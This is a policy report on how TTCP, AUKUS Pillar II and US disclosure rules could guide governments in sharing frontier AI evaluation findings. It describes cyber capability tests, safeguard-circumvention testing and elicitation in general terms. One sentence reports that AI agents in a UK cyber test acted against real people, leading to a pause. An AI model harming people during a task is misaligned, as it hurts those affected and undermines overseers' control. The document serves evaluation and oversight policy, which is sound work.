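# Allied defence science partnerships as precedents for sharing AI evaluation findings: TTCP and AUKUS Pillar II

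## AI evaluation findings and why governments hesitate to share them

Several governments now test the most advanced AI models, sometimes before their public release. They want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. The findings would be useful to allied governments that face the same model, but the government that holds them may hesitate to share them because the details could help an attacker, expose a company's secrets or spoil the test.

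Defence scientists have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Through The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have exchanged non-nuclear defence research, including classified work, for decades. TTCP has its own rules on who may use a result and who may pass it on. AUKUS Pillar II is newer. It is the part of the pact between Australia, the UK and the US that covers advanced military technology, including AI and autonomy, but not nuclear-powered submarines. What can governments learn from these two arrangements about how to share findings on frontier AI models (the most capable models of the day)?

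### What a finding contains

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what an advanced model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, the evaluator asks the model a set of questions and scores the answers. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps on its own. The resulting finding consists of a conclusion, the scores behind it, the conditions of the test, the tasks and methods, and the raw transcripts.

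The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. The institute used two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, it succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

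Those figures come from a simulated network with no active defenders, where the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. The AI Security Institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, but an official who heard only "three out of ten" might take it for a success rate against real companies.

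The tasks and methods are the exercises, the instructions and tools given to the model, and the scoring rules. They include capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model shows abilities it would not show by default. Without elicitation, a test can badly underestimate a model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of AI institutes.

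Transcripts record what the model did. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a typical one as containing the task instruction, the model's running comments, and each tool use with its output. For the study, the institute examined 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents built on nine models. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. An ally that received only the pass rates could not distinguish such failures, which reflect safeguards, from failures caused by a lack of skill.

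### What each part can give away

An attacker learns little from a bare conclusion except which model to try. Even so, leaked results could guide rivals or malicious actors toward lines of research they would not have thought promising, as Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. More detailed findings are more dangerous. A test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may need questions and answers that explain how to make one. A full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would amount to instructions for doing it again, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for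 eliciting more of those capabilities could be sensitive to share.

Sharing findings also risks exposing commercial secrets. Outside evaluators do better work when they know more about a model, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the information a company might give them into four groups: training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal evaluations, and its safety measures. A finding based on this information can reveal some of it, and the more a company has shared, the more it stands to lose from a leak.

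Test questions need protection even when they are harmless. Developers train models on vast amounts of public text, and if that text includes the questions, a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers. Evaluators call this contamination and can plant marker strings in a published test to help detect it, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute judges that only withholding a large share of the questions substantially reduces the risk. A well-meaning ally could therefore ruin a test by handling it carelessly.

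Withholding findings has risks too. The Canadian institute itself starts from as much openness as possible, since nobody can judge a result without knowing how the evaluators got it. Partial reporting can also mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns against publishing results only for models with safeguards switched on, because a model will then look less dangerous than it would be once someone defeats the safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviews of AI developers, considers a compromise in which the evaluators announce that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, but publish no findings. The paper grants that this offers some assurance, but outsiders could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems the evaluators found.

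The Canadian institute would decide what to share based on the audience. The public would get enough information to understand the result, developers would learn of the vulnerabilities in their own models, and trusted bodies such as governments may receive sensitive material "under appropriate controls". The post does not specify those controls. TTCP and AUKUS are relevant mainly because their members have had to write such controls down and work under them.

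### Who holds the findings

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the models, test them first and know most about them. In the UK government, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the science and technology department. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI may have changed its name again. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) listed as a partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same body. By then the US government had begun to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change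 that Terrill (2026) covers in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

Newer institutes exist in Canada, Australia, Singapore, France and elsewhere. Many of them meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Of the five TTCP countries, only New Zealand is not on the list.

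Defence and signals agencies form another group. Signals agencies intercept foreign communications and protect their own government's. The best known are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. They have expertise that the civil institutes lack. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public arm for computer security, supported the work to secure the tests.

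Governments often have evaluation findings only because a company gave them access to its models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access depends largely on agreement, and companies can withhold it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give UK AISI its new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Written commitments also leave companies discretion. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says only that the company will "aim to share relevant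 information" with governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

An institute that passes a finding to an ally may therefore risk losing information from companies. Thurnherr warns that if an institute shares a company's information too widely, the company may stop providing any that the law does not require. The main exception is models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free for anyone to download, because a government can test those without asking the company.

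### Findings, methods and access to the model

"Sharing evaluations" can mean sharing a finding, sharing a test method, or giving access to the model itself. A finding tells an ally what the testers learned, but the ally must either trust the work or ask for enough detail to check it. With the method, the ally can run the test itself on any model it can access. Access to the model lets the ally investigate questions the first government never thought of, but it usually needs the company's permission, since a government that has borrowed a model for testing does not own it.

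Thurnherr sorts the information that the British and American institutes hold by how freely they should share it with the Network. Members should get evaluation standards and general testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, by default. The institutes should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and also a model's results once it is on sale. Until then, they should keep both the results and access to the model out of the Network, though Thurnherr allows that either might go to particular trusted allies. The categories are broad and date from early 2025, and Thurnherr expected them to need frequent revision. The distinction between released and unreleased models has held up well, because a finding is most useful to an ally before release, which is also when the company has most reason to object.

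So far, the Network has published material that is relatively easy to share. The NAAIMES guidance explains how to run automated tests with existing question sets. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These omissions include much of what a security agency would most want to know. The Network focused on automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first.

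### The rules on passing information to another government

A government classifies a document by how much damage its disclosure would do, and the classification determines who may read it and how they must store it. The US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers routine business, and the Network's guidance is marked "OFFICIAL" although anyone can read it online. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified material, but they may see a particular item only if they need it for their work, a rule known as need-to-know.

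Releasability determines whether a particular government, rather than an individual, may receive a piece of information, and on what conditions. US documents often carry markings that show this. NOFORN bars release to any foreigner, while REL TO precedes a list of countries that may receive the document. Originator control applies after the information has been shared with another country. Whoever produced the information decides whether the recipient may pass it on, so a British agency holding an American secret cannot give it to Canada, or to the British public, on its own authority.

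Two discoveries about encryption were disclosed in very different ways. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, and noted that they affected no system in use. In December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that did affect cryptography in use, but gave no details. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of them from its US partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Whitehouse did not cite originator control, but that rule would lead to the same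 answer. Two days later the companies confirmed the flaws and said they were working with the US government (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

An evaluation finding does not always fit these rules. Contracts ordinarily protect a company's test result as a commercial secret, and it may become a state secret only when officials add what they know. Anthropic faced this problem when it worked with the US nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, on a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear technology. The agency had to keep some information classified, and the company had to protect its users' data. According to Anthropic, they generated hundreds of artificial test questions from examples that the agency supplied, so neither side had to share its protected information.

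Export controls can stop a transfer even when nothing is classified. These laws require permission to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners, and in the US they can apply to sharing with a foreigner already in the country. They can restrict access to the model itself as well as to findings about it. In June 2026 a US directive barred "any foreign national" from using two Anthropic models, including some of the company's own staff. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone.

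## How the United States decides to release classified information to an ally

Most frontier AI developers are American, so US release rules do more than any other country's to determine what allies can learn about frontier models. Because TTCP and AUKUS both operate under these rules, membership of either gives an ally no general right to classified US information. The Department of Defense's instruction *The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP)* (2012), for example, allows classified exchanges only within the limits of the National Disclosure Policy.

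### The policy and its conditions

The National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1) covers the release of classified military information to foreign governments and international organisations. It treats this information as a national asset, which officials may share only when the United States gets a clearly defined benefit. The Defense Department applies the policy through Directive 5230.11, *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992 version).

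The directive is still in force, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. GAO's summary links it to an executive order from 2009, so the department has probably revised some of the 1992 wording. The main conditions seem not to have changed. They also appear in DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook chapter from the Defense Security Cooperation University. An official may release information only if all five hold:

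1. The release is consistent with US foreign policy and national security objectives.
2. A leak would not create an unreasonable risk to the US position in military technology or operations.
3. The recipient will protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States does.
4. The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The release covers only what its purpose requires.

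The requirement of equal benefit favours allies that have something to trade. An ally that runs its own AI evaluations could offer findings in return, although other benefits, such as strengthening the ally, also count under the directive. The limit on scope would suit evaluation findings, because an official could release the conclusion and scores but withhold the transcripts.

The policy also divides military information into eight categories: the organisation and training of forces, equipment in service, applied research and development, production methods, combined operations with allies, the location and makeup of US forces, North American defence, and military intelligence. A classified annex sets the highest classification level each country may receive in each category. An ally might be eligible for Secret information about equipment it has bought but only Confidential information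 about how to manufacture it.

No category is specific to AI. A military evaluation of a frontier model would probably count as applied research and development, which includes experiments on possible military uses. Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days from December 2025 to produce a framework for reform, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), an archive copy of part of the annual defence law. The framework must include recommendations for updating the National Disclosure Policy for AI and other new technologies.

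### From request to decision

The decision usually starts with a foreign disclosure officer, an official trained to judge what a command or agency may release. The officer looks for an existing policy or an earlier decision that covers similar information for the same country. Officers act under a delegation letter, which lists what they may release, to whom and in what form, and what they must withhold.

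Even if the information falls within the country's limit and meets the five conditions, the officer still needs the originator's consent. The annex sets the limit but does not authorise any release. The directive also applies originator control to another government's classified information, which officers may pass on only with that government's written consent.

When a request exceeds the limit or fails a condition, the officer must refuse it or seek an exception from the National Disclosure Policy Committee. The State and Defense departments, the three military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff vote on every case. Other members, such as the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, may vote when they have a direct interest. The Secretary of Defense and the deputy secretary can also grant exceptions themselves.

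An applicant for an exception must address each condition separately, and explain what damage a leak would do and whether the recipient could reverse-engineer the technology. The Department of Defense does not accept a bare assurance that earlier releases to the same country have not leaked. The applicant must also say whether the exception is for a single occasion or continuing. Continuing exceptions are reviewed annually. The committee has ten working days to consider the request.

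In the meantime, US policy is to avoid giving an ally "false impressions" that information will be available, so officials need approval before making a proposal that could lead to a classified release. Under the directive, they must also remove references to unreleasable documents, where practical, from the material they hand over. This avoids requests that the United States would have to refuse, but it can also leave an ally unaware of which findings exist.

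Officials must record every release and denial, and summarise the analysis behind each denial. In 1992 the directive named a single database for these records, but in 2026 GAO found separate databases in each military department and review committee. Some officers could not see relevant policies or past cases from other departments, and some lacked the clearance to learn why a request had stalled or failed. The Defense Department was considering a common system, though officials worried that putting so much sensitive material in one place would create a security risk.

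GAO's figures on speed come mainly from arms sales and are officials' estimates, which GAO did not check independently. About 7,000 sales cases go through release review each year. One official estimated that more than 70% continue an existing sale and are approved on that basis. The first stage, in which an officer looks for a policy or precedent, can take from a few days to a year. Officials estimated that under 10% of requests are delayed at this stage and said that these usually involve a new technology. The first requests for frontier AI findings would probably be among the slower cases, since they would have few precedents.

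The process can move much faster when leaders make a case a priority. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials worked overtime and put other cases aside to finish some reviews within hours, and others in weeks when they would normally have taken a year. They were already short of staff: the Navy estimated that it needed 126 more full-time employees for this work, and six of ten organisations surveyed had missed review deadlines. When hostilities are under way or imminent, an exception also lets a US commander give information classified up to Top Secret to an allied force taking part in the operation and report it afterwards. A dangerous AI model would not qualify for this exception unless it became part of a military conflict.

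Deciding in advance may be a more practical remedy. The Defense Department writes what it calls anticipatory policies, which set out how it will review a particular technology for a group of countries before any of them requests it. It has also delegated some decisions on key allies and technologies that used to go to the committee. Officials say this saves about ten working days per case. An anticipatory policy for AI might establish that Britain and Australia can receive the scores from a certain kind of cyber test, leaving only unusual findings for individual review.

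### What the ally must promise

The United States negotiates general security agreements to meet the condition on equivalent protection. It has concluded them with about 72 countries, according to DSCU. A typical agreement defines classified information and limits the classification level of what the two governments may exchange. It also bars transfer to third parties without consent, sets security rules for companies, and requires an investigation if information leaks. These obligations apply to both governments, so the United States must also protect what it receives.

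The disclosure committee sends survey teams to check whether a government can protect American information as it has agreed to. The teams examine how the country vets staff, stores documents and supervises its defence companies, and they ask the local US embassy for its views. A survey can lead to a new agreement or a change to the country's limits in the annex.

For each transfer, the receiving government must also confirm in writing that the people who will see the information have the right clearances. The United States then sends the information through official channels, or others that both governments have approved, and the recipient signs a receipt. If the information leaks, the originating US body assesses the damage, and the committee considers whether to change the policy. A civil AI institute abroad would therefore need cleared staff and secure storage before it could receive a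 classified finding, even if its country had a long-standing agreement with the United States.

### How the decision appears on a document

A Secret paper that only the AUKUS countries may see would carry the line "SECRET//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR". Each paragraph also has its own marking, so an evaluator could write a summary that Britain and Australia may read and put the NOFORN material in an annex. If the evaluator marks the whole report NOFORN, someone must review it again before any of it can be shared with an ally.

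Critics often complain that American officials overuse NOFORN. The release process encourages this because a writer who applies the marking avoids the risk of an unauthorised disclosure, while the harm falls on an ally who may never learn that the document exists. It is hard to say how common overuse is. GAO's review describes delays, staff shortages and poor access to past decisions, but gives no figures on NOFORN.

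The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the US government, reports in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 declassification appeals are awaiting a ruling. More than half arose because an agency had missed the deadline for an initial response or a final decision. These appeals concern whether information should be classified at all, so they don't measure how often the NOFORN marking is unnecessary, but they do suggest that a mistaken marking may be slow to remove.

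### Which rules would cover an AI evaluation

The National Disclosure Policy applies to classified information that the Defense Department originates or controls, so many AI evaluations would fall outside it. Some would be unclassified, but agencies could still restrict them as controlled unclassified information (CUI), a label for material that law or policy protects. Which rules apply depends mostly on who produced the finding and what it contains.

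| Source of the finding | Likely status | Rules on release to an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department test of a model for military use | Classified military information | National Disclosure Policy and Directive 5230.11 |
| Intelligence agency assessment | Classified intelligence | The intelligence agencies' own release rules |
| Test that reveals nuclear weapons data | Atomic information | A separate set of rules for atomic information |
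| Unclassified CAISI test of a company's model | CUI, commercial secret or both | CUI rules, the agreement with the company and export controls |
| Company's test of its own model | Commercial secret | The company's decision, subject to export controls |

Military intelligence must satisfy both the defence policy and a separate intelligence directive, while national intelligence falls outside the defence categories. These boundaries are not always clear. The NSA is both part of the Defense Department and an intelligence agency, so its AI findings might fall on either side. A separate instruction covers atomic information (Department of Defense, 2011).

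CAISI, as part of the Commerce Department, does not produce military information when it tests a model for its own purposes. If officials classified one of its findings, the general rules on classified information would still require equivalent protection abroad and the originator's consent before anyone passed it on. The defence policy's limits by country would not automatically apply. Executive Order 13556 and its regulations govern who may receive controlled unclassified information (CUI), which covers unclassified findings that need protection (ISOO, 2026). A CUI label does not by itself exempt a document from a freedom of information request, but US law allows agencies to withhold trade secrets that a company gave them in confidence.

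Two directives from June 2026 move more of this work into classified channels. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments.

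The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to help produce standard methods for testing AI in national security, "at appropriate classification levels". It also directs the Secretary of State to prepare a strategy for giving allies findings from US intelligence analysis of foreign AI. It contains no similar instruction about American models, the models that most concern the other members of TTCP and AUKUS.

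### When company information can become classified

However dangerous a company's test result is, the US government can classify it only if it meets the conditions in Executive Order 13526. The White House issued the order in 2009, and ISOO confirmed in August 2026 that it still defines the rules. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the US government, and it must concern a listed subject, such as weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision and must expect disclosure to cause identifiable damage.

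When government staff evaluate a company's model and write up a finding, the finding passes this last test because the government produced it, even though the company owns the model. Work that a company does for the government under contract can also pass. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets rules for protecting classified information that contractors receive or develop themselves. If the NSA hired a developer to run a classified cyber test, the transcripts could be classified from the start.

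When a company instead tests its own model at its own expense and sends the results to an agency, the government neither owns nor produced those results, so it can classify them only if it controls them. An earlier White House order on classification defined control as an agency's authority "to regulate access to the information". Under that definition, holding a copy does not by itself give the agency control, particularly if the company supplied it under an agreement that reserves the company's rights. The agency could classify its own analysis and any secret facts it added, but the company's original would remain unclassified.

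The encryption flaws that AI companies reported to the NSA in 2026 illustrate the distinction. If a company found a flaw through its own research, telling the NSA would not make the company's knowledge a state secret, although the NSA's judgment about which government systems the flaw endangered could be one. Nuclear weapons data may be an exception, because the US government has argued that the Atomic Energy Act restricts such data even when a private person produced it.

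An ally may therefore be able to get from a company what a US agency cannot release, if the company is willing and export controls allow it. But a company's terms can also limit what an agency shares. Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, on terms covering confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. If those terms rule out sharing with foreign governments, an agency may have to withhold even an unclassified finding from an ally. If the finding is classified military information and needs an exception, the committee's ten working days would take up almost half of the 30-day period.

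## The Technical Cooperation Program and its rules on shared research

The US release process determines whether an ally may receive a research result. If the result is then shared through TTCP, the programme's rules determine which members may see it, what they may use it for, and who must agree before anyone else receives it. The fullest public account of these rules is the handbook *Policies, Organisation and Procedures in The Technical Cooperation Program* (2009), known as TTCP 201. It is a guide to the memorandum of understanding that the five countries' defence organisations signed in 1995, and the memorandum takes precedence where the two differ.

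Some of the 2009 handbook may be out of date. The members appear to have signed a newer memorandum, TTCP II, which may have changed some details. No later edition of the handbook appears to be public, and the US Department of Defense still relied on the 2009 text when it amended its instruction on TTCP in 2018.

### From two countries to five

On 25 October 1957, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, President Dwight Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan issued a Declaration of Common Purpose. They called national self-sufficiency "out of date" and promised to combine their countries' resources and share tasks. Canada joined immediately. The three governments put atomic research under one committee and all other military research under another, which became TTCP. Australia joined in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969, and the membership has not changed since.

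TTCP started with 8 specialist groups in 1958. By 1971 it had 17, which oversaw 57 working panels and 43 working groups. Concern that the programme had become too big and that some of its work had little value led to a complete review in late 1971. In March 1972 the members limited it to areas with high potential for mutual benefit. It had 11 groups in 2009.

TTCP operated for almost four decades without a formal memorandum. In 1994 the United States told the other members that, under a new legal interpretation, all its defence arrangements needed one. The five members signed a memorandum in Melbourne in October 1995 and amended it in 2000 and 2005.

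TTCP now also has a name that includes "Five Eyes". Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory describes the programme in *Five Eyes science and technology*, and the Canadian and Australian defence ministers used both names in a joint statement that Airforce Technology reported. TTCP is separate from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, although both have the same five member countries. TTCP's participants are defence organisations that share research rather than intercepted communications.

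### Who runs it and who can say no

Each country appoints a Principal, normally the head of its defence science organisation. Britain's Principal is the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser. The Principals meet once a year, with the host as chair, to set policy and approve the programme of work. Between meetings, their deputies in Washington, most of them embassy staff, handle daily business. In 2009 a single deputy at the Australian embassy served both Australia and New Zealand.

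Each group below the Principals covers a broad field such as sensors, aerospace, or defence against chemical and biological weapons. Its executive chair is supposed to act for all the members, while a national representative from each country looks after that country's interests. The groups set up technical panels, which can continue for years, and action groups, which work on one problem and then disband. Under US policy, an action group is expected to finish within about two years. Most researchers remain in their own national laboratories and share their work through these panels.

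TTCP covers basic research, early development and demonstrations of new technology. It does not cover developing a particular weapon for production, although members may study existing systems to learn what is possible.

The Principals' joint decisions must be unanimous, so any member can block a change to the rules. Formal projects need approval only from the countries taking part. Organisers should offer each activity to all five members, but two are enough to run it. Each Principal can keep their country out of an activity or withdraw it later. The US instruction also lets individual parts of the Defense Department decline any activity they think would not benefit the United States.

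A member with no interest in a topic therefore need not hold up the others, but it gives up any automatic right to the results by staying out.

### Three forms of cooperation

The simplest form of cooperation in TTCP is information exchange, in which members swap reports or hold workshops without doing research together. TTCP gives this a lower priority than joint work, but accepts that scientists often need to compare what they know before they can plan a study. The country that holds the information decides whether to disclose it.

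Members cooperate mostly by aligning their national research programmes. They compare plans, look for gaps and duplication, and divide up the work. A sample work plan in the handbook, for a panel on chemical and biological hazards, assigns Canada a computer model of wind in cities and Britain a set of wind-tunnel experiments, while all participants monitor wind in the field. In other cases, one country provides a test range for technology that several have developed, or scientists from different countries form a single team.

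Each TTCP country pays for its own part of the shared research and accepts the risk to its own people and equipment. The members promise only their best efforts, so a country whose priorities change can leave without breaking a binding agreement. This makes it easy to start work, but members cannot count on each other to finish their shares.

When they need that assurance, they can set up a formal project under a project arrangement, which is binding in international law. TTCP generally requires one if money will pass between countries, if one country will hire contractors for another, or if they want to develop something together. A project that depends on scarce resources such as ships may need one too. The arrangement covers objectives, division of work, finance and security.

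If the project involves classified material, its staff must also write a security and classification guide within three months of approval. No classified or controlled unclassified information may be transferred until the participating countries' security authorities have approved the guide.

### How members keep the exchange fair

The memorandum requires members to exchange information of "approximately equivalent value". Members judge the balance across the whole programme and over a reasonable period, so New Zealand could receive sensor data one year and contribute materials research later. This helps the smaller members, which could hardly match the United States in every field. The handbook provides no formula for valuing what each country gives. The United States still applies its own test of benefit when it releases classified information.

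Formal projects have a stricter rule, under which each country must bear a fair share of the costs and receives a fair share of the results. Contributions can include earlier research, loaned equipment and studies commissioned for the project. If contributions are unequal, the members could divide the results in proportion or give some countries fewer rights to use them. This is difficult in practice because TTCP deals mainly in information, which is hard to divide, so members usually contribute equal amounts and each can use all the results.

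### The three categories of information

The rules depend on where information came from. Background information originated outside the joint activity. National foreground information is what one country produced alone within the activity, and jointly generated foreground information is what the contributing participants produced together. A contributing participant is a member that puts resources into that activity, so a country can belong to TTCP without being one.

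| Information | Who sees it | Permitted use | Who approves release to a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, supplied in an information exchange | Other members, at the supplier's discretion | Information and evaluation only, unless the supplier agrees to more in writing | The supplier |
| Background, supplied for a joint activity | All contributing participants; other members if the supplier agrees | Carrying out the activity; its results may serve defence purposes | The supplier |
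| National foreground | All contributing participants; other members if the producing country agrees | Defence purposes | The producing country |
| Jointly generated foreground | All contributing participants; other members if all contributing participants agree | Defence purposes | All contributing participants |
| TTCP publications | Normally all five members | Defence purposes, unless the publication has a narrower restriction | All five members |

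A member outside the activity needs permission both to see the information and to use it. The originating country can grant both permissions for background and national foreground information, but every contributing participant must agree if the information was jointly generated.

A member country has to share background information only if it considers the information necessary or useful for the activity and can release it without infringing anyone's commercial rights or breaking its own disclosure rules. It can therefore join a trial without sharing all its earlier research.

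The handbook is inconsistent about what recipients may do with background information. Its main text allows them to use it only for the activity itself, while its summary table allows use for defence purposes in general. A careful recipient would follow the narrower rule or ask the supplier.

Computer software follows the same rules on disclosure, use and release as other information.

#### What counts as a defence purpose

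TTCP defines "defense purposes" broadly, to include manufacture or any other use, anywhere in the world, by or for a member's armed forces. The term also covers lawful use by or for the members' governments in the interest of national security and civil defence. TTCP acknowledges that the restriction to these purposes sounds severe, but says it allows nearly everything a defence organisation would want to do.

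The main exclusion is sales and other transfers. A member could build a jointly developed technique into its own aircraft, or pay a company to do so, but would need written permission to sell those aircraft to a non-member.

Permission for evaluation only is much narrower. The recipient may study the information and judge its military value but may not apply it. TTCP uses this restriction to protect both commercially valuable material and sensitive government information, and prints it on the report's cover so that later readers know the limit.

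#### Reports for all five members, or for fewer

TTCP technical reports normally go to all five countries. The contributing participants can instead issue a limited-release report, marked "Eyes Only" for the countries they name. Their national representatives must agree unanimously, and TTCP discourages limited release unless a country's disclosure policy, commercial rights or another compelling reason requires it. Releasing the report more widely later requires unanimous written agreement.

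Some limited-release reports contain mainly a company's or government's proprietary background information, which readers need in order to use the results in another report. Recipients may use these background reports only as far as needed to apply those results. This lets a country supply essential technical detail without giving its partners a general right to exploit it.

The members can also make a report public if all the contributing participants and the Washington deputies agree. They did this with GUIDEx, a guide to designing defence experiments.

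### Classification, networks and seconded staff

TTCP members can normally exchange information classified up to Secret, and Top Secret information if the countries supplying it agree. National release rules still apply, and each country's representatives must obtain the necessary releases before they disclose anything at a meeting. TTCP settles in advance how recipients may use and pass on what they receive.

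If the originator marks a document as controlled unclassified information, only people who need it may have access, and they may use it only for the purposes in the memorandum. The restrictions on third parties also apply.

In 2009 TTCP had a secure website and an encrypted email service for sensitive but unclassified material. For anything up to Secret, its scientists used Griffin, which linked the five countries' classified email networks. They could also send documents through embassies. Australia, New Zealand and Britain had a classification called Restricted, and their staff could not share Restricted papers through the website or encrypted email. Because the five countries classified information differently, even low-level documents could need a more secure channel.

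A member can also send a scientist to work in another member's laboratory. The two countries must agree on the scientist's duties, which must support a specific TTCP activity and may not include acting as a liaison officer for the home government. The host arranges the security clearance and pays the costs of the work, while the home country continues to pay the salary. Everything the host shows the scientist counts as information supplied to the home government. A secondment can therefore give a country practical knowledge that a report would leave out, but the rules on disclosure still apply.

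### Contractors and other outsiders

A company from one of the five countries is not a third party, but it still needs approval to access TTCP information. The national representatives of all contributing participants must consent, or the panel's national leaders if they hold delegated authority. The company must also accept confidentiality terms. For a private company from any other country, the Principals of all five members must agree, including those whose countries have no part in the activity. Multinational companies can be hard to classify, so organisers who are unsure can ask the deputy assigned to their group or apply the stricter rules for third parties.

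A company that supplies a service or a facility needs no special approval if it has no access to TTCP information. This can be hard to guarantee. In a trial at sea, for example, a crew may work close enough to the scientists to see data and working notes, so the organisers might need a contract with confidentiality terms.

Governments outside TTCP can take part in information exchanges, including workshops, if they sign a confidentiality arrangement. To join the research, they need a separate agreement, because TTCP treats that work as outside its scope. The Principals of the contributing participants must authorise it. In this respect, involving a foreign government is easier than involving a foreign company, which needs approval from all five participants.

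A government that hires a company to produce TTCP information must try to obtain enough rights for its partners to use the results. It may have to demand more rights than usual from the company, or deny it rights it would normally keep. Each participating country also receives a free licence to use any resulting patent for defence purposes. These terms help governments use each other's research, but they could discourage a company that expects to sell the same technology elsewhere.

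When a third party requests jointly generated information, the group's executive chair and the national representatives of the contributing participants first decide whether they favour release. If they do, each representative seeks formal authorisation at home. The chair prepares a memorandum on who wants the information and why, whether the requested part can be separated from the rest, and what the military and commercial consequences might be. The chair can release the information only after every contributing participant has agreed in writing.

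### A sensor trial with three members

Suppose Australia, Britain and Canada test a sensor for detecting small drones. Australia provides the test range. Canada flies the drones and records their positions. Britain brings the sensor and measurements from one of its own earlier trials. Analysts from all three countries then work out how reliably the sensor detects the drones.

The earlier British measurements are background information. Canada's position records are national foreground information, because Canada produced them alone during the trial. The analysis of the sensor's reliability is jointly generated. All three countries can see all of this material, and each may use the analysis to improve its own air defences. But under the handbook's narrower rule, Australia and Canada would have to ask Britain before using the British measurements for an unrelated project.

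New Zealand now asks for the results. It belongs to TTCP but did not contribute to the trial, so Britain decides whether to share its earlier measurements, and Canada decides whether to share its position records. All three contributors must agree before New Zealand can have the joint analysis, and they would also have to approve its use of the material.

The simplest way to include New Zealand would be to publish the analysis as an ordinary TTCP report, which all five members would receive. But Britain might object if the analysis revealed a weakness in a sensor its forces already used. The three countries could then issue a limited-release report for themselves alone, excluding the United States as well as New Zealand.

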